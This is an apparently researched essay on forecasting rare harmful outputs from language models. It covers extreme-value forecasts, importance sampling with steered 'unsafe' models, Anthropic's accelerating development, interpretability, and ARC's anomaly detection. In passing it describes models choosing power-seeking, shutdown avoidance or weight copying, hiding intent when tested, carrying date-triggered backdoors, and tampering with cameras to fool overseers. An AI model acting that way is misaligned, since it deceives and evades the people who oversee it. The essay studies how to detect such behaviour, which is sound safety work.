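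Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that typical test sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. They therefore measure how close each test came to a failure. Similarly, an engineer who puts heavy loads on 100 bridges learns more from how far each one bends than from knowing that none collapsed.

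### Forecasting from near misses

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same query in different ways. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. If this chance is 1 in 1,000, a test that samples a single answer will nearly always record the query as safe. Repeated sampling distinguishes such a query from a harmless one.

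Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger number of users will send worse queries than any in the test. The method forecasts how bad they will be:

1. Collect perhaps 1,000 test queries of the kind that users will send, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p but has no upper limit, so extending a line through the scores can never produce a probability above 1.
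3. Take the ten highest scores, and plot each against the logarithm of S, the fraction of queries that score higher. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where a is negative.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in 100,000 would exceed, and convert that score back into a probability.

A straight line on this plot means that the exponent of the probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should shrink to 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and to 1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, compared with about once in 10,000 for the worst of the 1,000 test queries.

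Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, is the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel type, in which the fraction of values above a given level falls exponentially as the level rises. Hydrologists use the same theory to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

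The theory partly answers Taleb's objection that many distributions fit the same past data but give different predictions beyond it, because it greatly reduces the number of candidates. But it describes very large samples, and the ten worst queries in a small test may not be extreme enough for it to apply. With only ten points, a different set of test queries can also give a noticeably different line.

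### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tried the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its refusals trained away wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and checked them against much larger sets, of up to 500,000 queries in one experiment. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, rather than the probability of any harmful answer.

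They also studied what they call misaligned actions. The queries were 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a model), each setting up an assistant with a different job and personality. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to gain power, avoid being switched off or copy its weights elsewhere.

For comparison, the researchers also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which gave ordinary queries as much weight as the worst ones. In the table, an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

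| What they forecast | Average error, extreme value method | Average error, bell curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold, from 1,000 tests | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 tests | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

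Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the truth. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The method is therefore usually good but occasionally very wrong, and a developer cannot know beforehand which kind of forecast she has. Larger tests help; with 90,000 queries instead of 900, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous substances were within a factor of ten.

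The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too low makes a system look safer than it is. The extreme value method underestimated the worst query's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

Risk can also build up when no single query is especially dangerous, because tiny chances of harm add up over many uses. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments. A developer who only searches for successful attacks, and repairs the model when she finds one, would miss this risk.

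The results for misaligned actions are harder to interpret. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. But a developer most needs a forecast when no test prompt has yet made the misaligned option the likelier choice, and in those cases the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, a smaller advantage. Jones and colleagues add that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what it does in open-ended situations. In the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, the agents took a long series of steps that nobody had given them as options.

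The largest deployments in these experiments were about a thousand times the size of the test. Forecasting a billion uses from 1,000 tests means extrapolating by a factor of a million, which is twice as far on a logarithmic scale, and nobody has checked a forecast over that distance. A developer could instead run a million test queries, which would bring a billion uses within the range that Jones and colleagues studied.

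### Rare answers to a single question

Measuring elicitation probabilities takes many samples, so Jones and colleagues relied on fixed sentences and keywords. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure the probability of any harmful answer to a given question with fewer samples.

They began by asking five small models 313 harmful questions, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the questions. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

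To avoid sampling so many answers, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, an established method for estimating the probability of rare events. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, which made it more likely to comply. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The sum of these weights, divided by the number of samples, estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer.

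For example, suppose harmful answers have a total probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model, and each is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version. Of 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful, and each gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is 50 × 1/1,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the true probability. With 500 answers from the original model, the chance of seeing even one harmful answer would be only about 5%.

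In the experiments, this method matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts in response to leading but harmless questions. But some estimates are too small to check. For one question, Angell and colleagues put the probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully at 5 in a trillion, whereas 10,000 samples with no harmful answers could only show that it was below about 3 in 10,000. The method can also underestimate the risk if the original model sometimes misbehaves in a way that the unsafe version rarely does.

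Small changes in wording greatly changed the probability of a harmful answer. Another model, Grok-3, rewrote each question 25 times without trying to make a harmful answer more likely. Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance of giving one to a rewrite of that question. A precise estimate for one question is therefore almost useless for predicting what will happen when thousands of people ask it in their own words.

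Estimates for many questions together were more useful. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the rewritten questions to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the questions at random, so rewrites of the same question almost certainly ended up in both groups. This made the task easier than predicting the response to a new topic.

### What the forecasts take for granted

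Both methods require someone to describe the harm beforehand. Jones and colleagues need a rule for deciding whether an answer shows the behaviour, and Angell and colleagues use a second AI model as a judge. The description can be broad, such as "helps with something harmful", but the judge must still recognise the harm. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned system could behave harmfully in ways that a judge fails to detect. These methods can therefore estimate the probability of a harm that someone has foreseen (a grey swan), but they cannot find one that nobody has foreseen (a black swan).

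The forecasts also hold only if users' queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues varied the number of queries but not their type. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that ordinary users will find new uses for it as it becomes more capable. They suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release to update the forecast as use changes. This would help with gradual changes, but a new kind of attack could succeed before it appeared in the data.

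Developers can instead search deliberately for inputs that cause harm. This search doesn't depend on typical use, but Jones and colleagues note that it may find failures too rare to occur in practice, or cover the wrong inputs and miss failures that would occur. It usefully supplements forecasting but doesn't give the probability of a failure.

Recursive self-improvement creates a further problem, because an elicitation probability applies to only one model. In Angell and colleagues' results, the original question about xenophobia was about 1,500 times as likely to get a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B as from Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size. Successive models from one company may be more alike, but a developer cannot assume so without measuring.

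A forecast therefore stops being useful when a new model replaces the one tested, which now happens quickly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, between August and September, and between September and October 2026. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two variants of a single model, on 9 November. If a new model arrives every six weeks and a full set of tests takes three weeks, each forecast is useful for only the three weeks before the next model arrives.

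Developers can repeat the tests for every model, and more efficient sampling makes this more practical. But Anthropic's staff already use unreleased models for research, so tests that finish just before public release come too late to prevent harm inside the company. The tests also measure only the model's own behaviour, not that of the successor it is helping to build.

### Black swans in a world that does not change

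More data may not help people who misinterpret it, even if the model and its use stay the same. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) argues that black swans can arise in a completely stable environment because people misjudge how likely an event is and how bad it would be.

Lee and colleagues describe the world as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions, and each action in a given state brings a reward or a loss. People see a distorted version of it. If R is the true reward of an action in some state, people perceive it as u(R). The action is a black swan if it meets two conditions:

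- **It is much worse than people think.** The true loss exceeds the perceived loss by more than some large constant C, or R − u(R) < −C.
- **It is rare, but people believe it is impossible.** Its true probability is above zero and below some small number ε, while its perceived probability is exactly zero.

For example, an action that causes a loss of 1,000 and happens once in 100,000 steps is a black swan to people who think it would cause a loss of 10 and can never happen. To someone with an accurate view of the same world, it is an ordinary rare loss. On this definition, black swans depend on the observer, which Taleb also says but Barth and Schreft deny.

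The most important result is that more experience does not correct a distorted view of the world. As people observe for longer, their estimates approach the values they would get if their distorted view were true. Lee and colleagues derive a minimum gap between that view and reality, which holds however long people observe. An evaluator can make the same mistake. If a test counts any completed task as a success, an agent that completes the task by breaking into another computer will raise its score, and running more tests will make the score more precise without correcting the error.

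Lee and colleagues' main historical example is less convincing. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt within 72 hours in 2008, and they argue that only investors' perception of it changed in that time, since its official capacity to absorb losses stayed at 11.7%. But investors' perception is part of the environment for a bank that depends on short-term loans, so the environment changed when lenders lost confidence and stopped lending.

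Lee and colleagues illustrate their account of human psychology with an example that does not fit their definition of a black swan. In the example, people pay 15 to insure against a 1% chance of losing 1,000, although the expected loss is only 10. These people give a rare loss too much weight, whereas a black swan requires them to give it none. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose work Lee and colleagues build on, noted in 1979 that people tend either to ignore very unlikely events or to overweight them. The definition covers only the events that people ignore, and Lee and colleagues leave identifying those events to future work.

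### Events that give a warning

The physicist Didier Sornette was more optimistic about prediction. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), he argued that many of the most extreme events, which he called dragon-kings, result from a different mechanism than smaller events of the same type, and that this mechanism often gives warning signs. Paris, for instance, is far larger than the sizes of other French cities would suggest.

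In many of Sornette's examples, a feedback loop drives a system towards a tipping point. Before a financial crash, rising prices attract buyers, who push prices up faster still. The warning sign is faster-than-exponential growth. In exponential growth, each doubling takes the same time. If the first doubling instead takes 12 months, the next six, the next three and so on, infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months. Real systems break down or run into limits before then, but shrinking doubling times show that the current trend cannot last.

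Jones and colleagues extend a straight line from near misses to the worst cases, assuming that both come from the same distribution. Dragon-kings come from a different mechanism, so the line can badly underestimate them. Sornette would look for signs of that mechanism instead of extending the line.

His approach suits recursive self-improvement in one respect, because self-improvement is also a feedback loop. It could warn people that the pace of progress is about to change, but it would be less useful for predicting what a particular system will do. An AI agent that concealed its intentions, like the turkey's farmer, would be hard to predict from any trend in its past behaviour.

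### The record of forecasts about pace

To spot such a feedback loop, people must first tell whether progress is speeding up, which has proved difficult. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It originally estimated that this length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of its figures, METR mentioned at the time that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but it had only six data points for this. Its 2026 update pointed to growth of about tenfold a year. Over two years, that rate would produce a 100-fold increase, compared with 11-fold at the original rate.

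Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four other measures and found mixed results. On three of them, a faster trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, fitted the data best. These models improved about two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Several other curves also fitted the first three measures well enough that Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

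The debate resumed in 2026 when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded that it was "too early to tell", because Mythos was a single data point and might reflect a large one-off increase in computing power. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considered what would happen if the length of tasks began to double every month, growing about 4,000-fold in a year, but warned against putting much confidence in an extrapolation from so little data.

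Caution of this kind delays detection, because a change in a trend becomes clear only after several new models have followed it. If a company produces a new model every two months and analysts need four of them to be confident, they will recognise an acceleration eight months after it began.

Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) describes the amended share-sale filing that Anthropic made public on 2 November 2026. In it, the company warns investors that data on the pace of development arrive late, so it may not identify a significant acceleration until after it has happened. It also says that it could imminently reach the threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. It bases this on internal estimates and on what it expects of future models, not current ones.

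A statement that a company may be about to cross its own safety threshold is unusually specific for such a document. Companies have legal reasons to mention every risk they can think of, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called most of the contents boilerplate. An independent investigation by METR soon supported the statement. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

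METR was confident that faster growth in computing power, one of Todd's alternative explanations, was not the cause. Its best guess was that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the effects simply add up, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast.

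Anthropic's published estimates had been lower. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model in September, put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. METR's estimate on the same kind of index was higher, at 1.9 times, mainly because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR's 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, so the three estimates are compatible. Still, people who relied on Anthropic's published figures would have thought progress was slower than it probably was. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's judgement that the company's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

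Independent forecasters also guessed too low. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the new report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Three days earlier, the company had said it might soon reach that threshold. People with access to much of the same information disagreed about whether the event they were forecasting had already happened.

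METR's estimate could be wrong in either direction. Infobae notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may be improving faster than on others. It also notes that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. But automating more research could speed up progress further. METR found no obstacle that would prevent this in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation and was not confident in that conclusion.

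Outsiders cannot easily check any of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster, which would make the risks worse. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including how it stands against its policy.

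## The case that explaining AI systems can reveal dangers in advance

Someone who understands how a system works can draw conclusions about how it would behave in untested situations. Tests alone show only what the system has done so far. In a talk called *Low probability estimation*, the researcher Jacob Hilton gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. It would pass ordinary tests until then, but it would already contain the mechanism that recognises the date, which an investigator might find.

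Supporters of this view disagree about whether people need to be able to understand the explanations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Hilton works, thinks large models are too complicated for that and is trying to produce explanations that only an algorithm can use.

### Kepler, Newton and untested cases

Li, Ji and Zhang argue in *From Kepler to Newton* (2022) that explainable AI can help people prevent or prepare for a technological singularity, in which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence. They worry about AI that makes scientific discoveries and stores them in neural networks nobody can interpret. Machines would then accumulate knowledge that people could use but not understand, and people might eventually lose control of the machines. They therefore want AI to explain each discovery in terms people can follow.

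They demonstrated the idea on observations of Mars that Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler made about 400 years ago. They trained a neural network to predict the planet's position, then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that reproduces the network's predictions. This recovered Kepler's first two laws of planetary motion. The network alone would have been good enough to make a calendar, but astronomers would have learned nothing from it about why Mars moves as it does.

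A formula can also cover cases outside the data. Kepler's third law says that T² = a³, where T is the time a planet takes to orbit the Sun, in years, and a is its average distance from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance. A planet at distance 4 should therefore take 8 years, even if nobody has observed a planet there. In Newton's theory of gravity, the time also depends on the mass M of the star, so that T² = a³/M when M is measured in Suns. Around a star four times as heavy as the Sun, the same orbit takes only 4 years. Foreseeing unprecedented AI behaviour requires an explanation like Newton's, which shows when a formula that fits earlier observations will fail.

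But a correct formula can come with a mistaken explanation. Li and colleagues note that Kepler's laws predicted the planets' motion well, but he wrongly tried to explain them by magnetism. Their own demonstration was easier than the real problem because the answer was short and they already knew it. Even so, a person had to interpret one of the quantities in the AI's formula as a force.

Their argument also has a gap, because an AI system can explain its discoveries without explaining itself. It could give physicists a clear new law and still conceal what it planned to do next.

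Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied the argument to the systems themselves in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Developers train models rather than writing them line by line, so nobody can look up why a model does what it does. Training can also teach a model to appear well behaved, in which case good test results are weak evidence that it is safe. Amodei wanted interpretability to serve as an independent check, much as a brain scan can reveal an illness before the patient has symptoms. He hoped it would reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, but feared that extremely powerful AI might arrive first.

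As evidence of progress, he described an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was a flaw to find, whereas nobody knows in advance whether a new model has one.

### Scores, features and circuits

Feature attribution, the simplest method, often scores the parts of an input with Shapley values from game theory. To calculate them, an algorithm adds the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and scores each part by the average change in the model's output that adding it causes.

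These scores can omit the information an investigator needs to predict a new case. Suppose a filter blocks an email containing the words "urgent" and "password". If the filter blocks only emails with both words, whichever word is added second triggers the block, so each word gets a score of 0.5. If it blocks emails with either word, whichever is added first triggers the block, so each word again gets 0.5. The scores therefore don't show whether the filter would block an email with only one of the words. The investigator could remove a word and run the filter again, but that would be another test rather than a prediction from the scores.

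Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside a model. At each step, a language model represents its input as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Single activations are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that approximates the list x as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction vⱼ, and its weight aⱼ measures how active it is. Training adjusts the dictionary to minimise ‖x − Σaⱼvⱼ‖² + λΣ|aⱼ|. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once.

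Many of the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a model have a recognisable meaning. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found one in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it the model claimed to be the bridge. If researchers found a feature for deceiving users, they could watch for it on untested inputs. But ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that a sparse autoencoder learns its features from ordinary data, which is unlikely to contain any input that leads to catastrophe. A feature for lethality could be very informative about catastrophes but almost useless for reconstructing typical activations, so the autoencoder might never learn it.

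Circuit tracing follows how a model's features activate one another as it produces an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated features for Texas, which then helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". An investigator who knows this circuit can predict how the model will answer questions about other cities. However, the trace covers only one prompt, and a different prompt might use a route that nobody has traced. Even for this prompt, the researchers found a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the two-step route.

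In 2026 researchers also developed ways to turn a model's internal states into sentences. A natural language autoencoder uses one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Because the description can be about anything, it might reveal a danger that nobody had thought to look for. But the description, read in its ordinary sense, may be false even if the reconstruction is accurate, because the words only have to carry enough information for the second model. Researchers also have to run the model on an input to get an activation, so the method cannot show what the model will do in 2032 unless they test it on inputs like those it will receive then.

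### Estimating a catastrophe from its parts

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the chance of a catastrophe without having to find an input that causes one. Searches for dangerous inputs can miss those that users or attackers later find, and ARC adds that an intelligent system may behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested.

Its approach assumes a catastrophe detector C, a program that returns 1 if a model's output would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The goal is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1, where M is the model and x is an input drawn from D, which describes how likely each input is. Low probability estimation means trying to estimate this probability when it is too small for ordinary sampling.

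Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when it both concludes that nobody is watching and recognises a password to a critical system. Each of these internal conditions holds on 1 in 10,000 inputs. If they are independent, both hold on 1 input in 100 million, so a test of a million inputs has only about a 1% chance of including a catastrophe. But each condition will occur about 100 times in the same test, so a developer who knows about both can estimate each probability to within about 10%, multiply them, and predict about ten catastrophes in a billion uses.

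The multiplication works only if she knows how the conditions depend on each other. The probability of both is the probability of the first times the probability of the second when the first holds. If the model recognises the password in 1% of the cases where it thinks nobody is watching, the probability of a catastrophe is one in a million, and a billion uses would cause 1,000 catastrophes instead of ten. A test of a million inputs would still have a 37% chance of finding no catastrophe.

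ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a more extreme example, with three independent conditions that each have a probability of one in a million. The probability that all three hold is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who understands this structure needs about 3 million samples to estimate that probability, whereas ordinary sampling would need about 10¹⁸. ARC hopes to work out the conditions, and how they depend on each other, from the structure of the model, the detector and the inputs.

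The estimates might not have to be precise. ARC argues that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by accident, because doing so would take complicated actions. A model that intends harm but hides it would occasionally mistake a test for the real world, so its probability of catastrophe should be far higher than a harmless model's, even if both are tiny. A rough estimate could be enough to distinguish them. This works only if the model hiding its intent can make such mistakes, and one with a sufficiently well-chosen signal for when to act might not make them.

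### Explanations that only an algorithm can use

ARC borrows its idea of an explanation from mathematics, where people often have good reasons to believe things they cannot prove. For example, nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two), but their frequency can be estimated. About 1 in 21 numbers near a billion is prime. If a number's being prime had no bearing on whether the number two above it is prime, about 1 in 430 numbers near a billion would begin a twin pair. But the two are related, since if one is odd the other must be too. Correcting for this and similar facts raises the estimate to about 1 in 325, which agrees well with actual counts. ARC calls such arguments heuristic explanations. They start by assuming that things are independent, then correct for each known reason they are not.

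ARC believes that every surprising regularity in a computation has an explanation of this type, a claim it calls the no-coincidence principle. To tell good explanations from bad ones, it has proposed a method called surprise accounting, which adds the arbitrary bits in an explanation to the bits of surprise it leaves unexplained. A lower total means a better explanation. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. To someone who expected it to guess, this is as surprising as 1,000 coin tosses all landing heads, or 1,000 bits of surprise. An explanation that lists the right answers removes this surprise but contains 1,000 arbitrary bits, so the total is no lower. An explanation that contains 200 arbitrary bits and leaves 50 bits unexplained brings the total down to 250.

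The explanations need not make sense to people. ARC expects them to be in a formal language, and perhaps to be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. This avoids Yampolskiy's argument that no explanation of a large model can be both accurate and understandable, but people would have to trust the algorithm that processes the explanations.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that such an algorithm can estimate a network's average output at least as well as sampling can. In its simplest form, it says that for every network design there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation of roughly the same length as the weights or shorter. Whatever tolerance ε one chooses, the estimator then meets three conditions:

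1. It takes no longer than running the network on 1/ε² inputs, up to a constant factor.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what sampling 1/ε² inputs achieves on average.
3. It is mechanistic, meaning that it derives the estimate from the network's structure.

For ε = 0.01, the estimator must match a sample of 10,000 inputs. An explanation could satisfy this version by just stating the average. ARC prevents this by adding a randomly chosen context to each question and requiring accuracy on average over all contexts, so one stored answer is not enough.

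ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but an example shows what it means. Suppose a network's inputs are strings of 20 bits, and a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator gives 0.0001, because it counts only the 100 inputs it has run, out of roughly a million, and doesn't extrapolate to the rest unless the explanation supports doing so. This is the right way to treat a network that might behave well only on the inputs somebody is likely to check, though it looks perverse for a network that behaves the same whether or not it is checked.

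An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC conjectures that an algorithm could build the explanation while the network trains, using about as much computation as the training itself. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of ARC gives a reason not to wait until training has finished. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what one could learn by running it. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, analysing them afterwards would be hopeless. An outside inspector who receives only the finished weights might therefore be unable to use ARC's methods, even if those methods work for the developer.

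The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, with random weights. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how its average, spread and finer details change at each layer, without running the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events, where it sometimes estimated, with an error below 30%, probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect with the same amount of arithmetic.

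In practice the algorithm often took longer than sampling, because nobody had optimised it for real hardware. It also relies on the weights being random, which is a more serious limitation. Training creates the kind of structure that the algorithm ignores, and dangerous behaviour would be part of that structure. ARC hopes to supply the missing information as "advice" that it updates at each step of training, but does not yet have a method for this.

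### Experiments on small language models

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes how Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested methods for estimating low probabilities on three small trained language models, with one, two and four layers. They used each method to estimate how often a model would choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word) on random inputs from eight sources, including random English words and fragments of computer code. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Each method could use only about as much computation as running the model 65,000 times, so plain sampling would usually have found nothing.

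Two of the four methods used importance sampling. They searched for inputs that made the model more likely to choose the token, then corrected their estimates for the bias this introduced, much as Angell and colleagues did with answers. One method adjusted each position in the input separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, so it could find combinations of tokens that had this effect only together.

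The other two methods extrapolated from the model's internal activations, without needing to find an input that produced the token. The simpler one fitted a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, split each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part as if they were independent. With 65,000 recorded activations, this gives about 4 billion artificial ones.

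Both importance sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. This was a disappointing result for ARC's purposes, because the methods that searched for bad inputs did better than those that analysed the model's internals. ARC replies that searching must fail in some cases. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which scrambles it irreversibly, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. But the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

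A re-evaluation in July 2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), complicated the ranking. Parulekar and Liu object that Wu and Hilton's scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in real use. Parulekar and Liu designed a rule that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

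They also tried a new method, GA-AMLS, which divides a rare event into more common steps. It starts with a population of typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If one in ten activations passes each stage and the token appears after six stages, its probability is about one in a million. The methods made different kinds of mistakes:

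| Method | How it works | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importance sampling | Searches for inputs that produce the token | Often estimates zero for the rarest tokens |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | Recombines parts of activations as if they were independent | Estimates too high, especially for the rarest tokens |
| GA-AMLS | Moves activations towards the token in stages | Closest to the truth on average, but less consistent between tokens |

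When over- and underestimates counted about equally, GA-AMLS did best on the one- and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition beat GA-AMLS. The original scoring rule penalises underestimates much more, with a penalty of 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Quadratic logit decomposition, the older method, therefore benefited from its tendency to overestimate. A safety team might reasonably prefer overestimates, but they may not distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

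GA-AMLS also has a problem with dependence, because it assumes a distribution of activations in which the coordinates are independent. Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates to a mismatch between this distribution and the real one at the extremes. The reference probabilities used to check its estimates are also uncertain for very rare tokens. They came from about 4.3 billion samples, in which a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times, so the standard error is roughly half the estimate.

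All these results concern a single token from a small model on artificial inputs. As ARC admits, a developer who feared a particular token could block it. The behaviour that worries people involves long answers or plans carried out in the world, and these experiments did not test whether the methods extend to it.

### When a model succeeds for the wrong reason

Low probability estimation depends on a detector that recognises catastrophes, but a capable system might do harm that looks like success. ARC's second proposed use for explanations, mechanistic anomaly detection, is meant for such cases. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, illustrates it in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. In all the training examples, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. ARC would find an explanation of how the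 system normally keeps the diamond in view. If the system later stole the diamond and tampered with the cameras, they would still show a diamond, but the explanation would no longer fit, so the anomaly detector would raise an alarm.

This part of ARC's programme comes closest to catching a black swan, because nobody has to imagine the theft in advance. But harmless events can also be unprecedented. In Matolcsi's example, robbers attack with a swarm of tiny robots and the AI system defends the diamond with a swarm of its own. The cameras show the diamond because it is still there, but it was protected in a way that never occurred in training. Matolcsi expects constant false alarms, perhaps whenever a robber brings an unfamiliar drill. Other ARC researchers expected them only in stranger cases.

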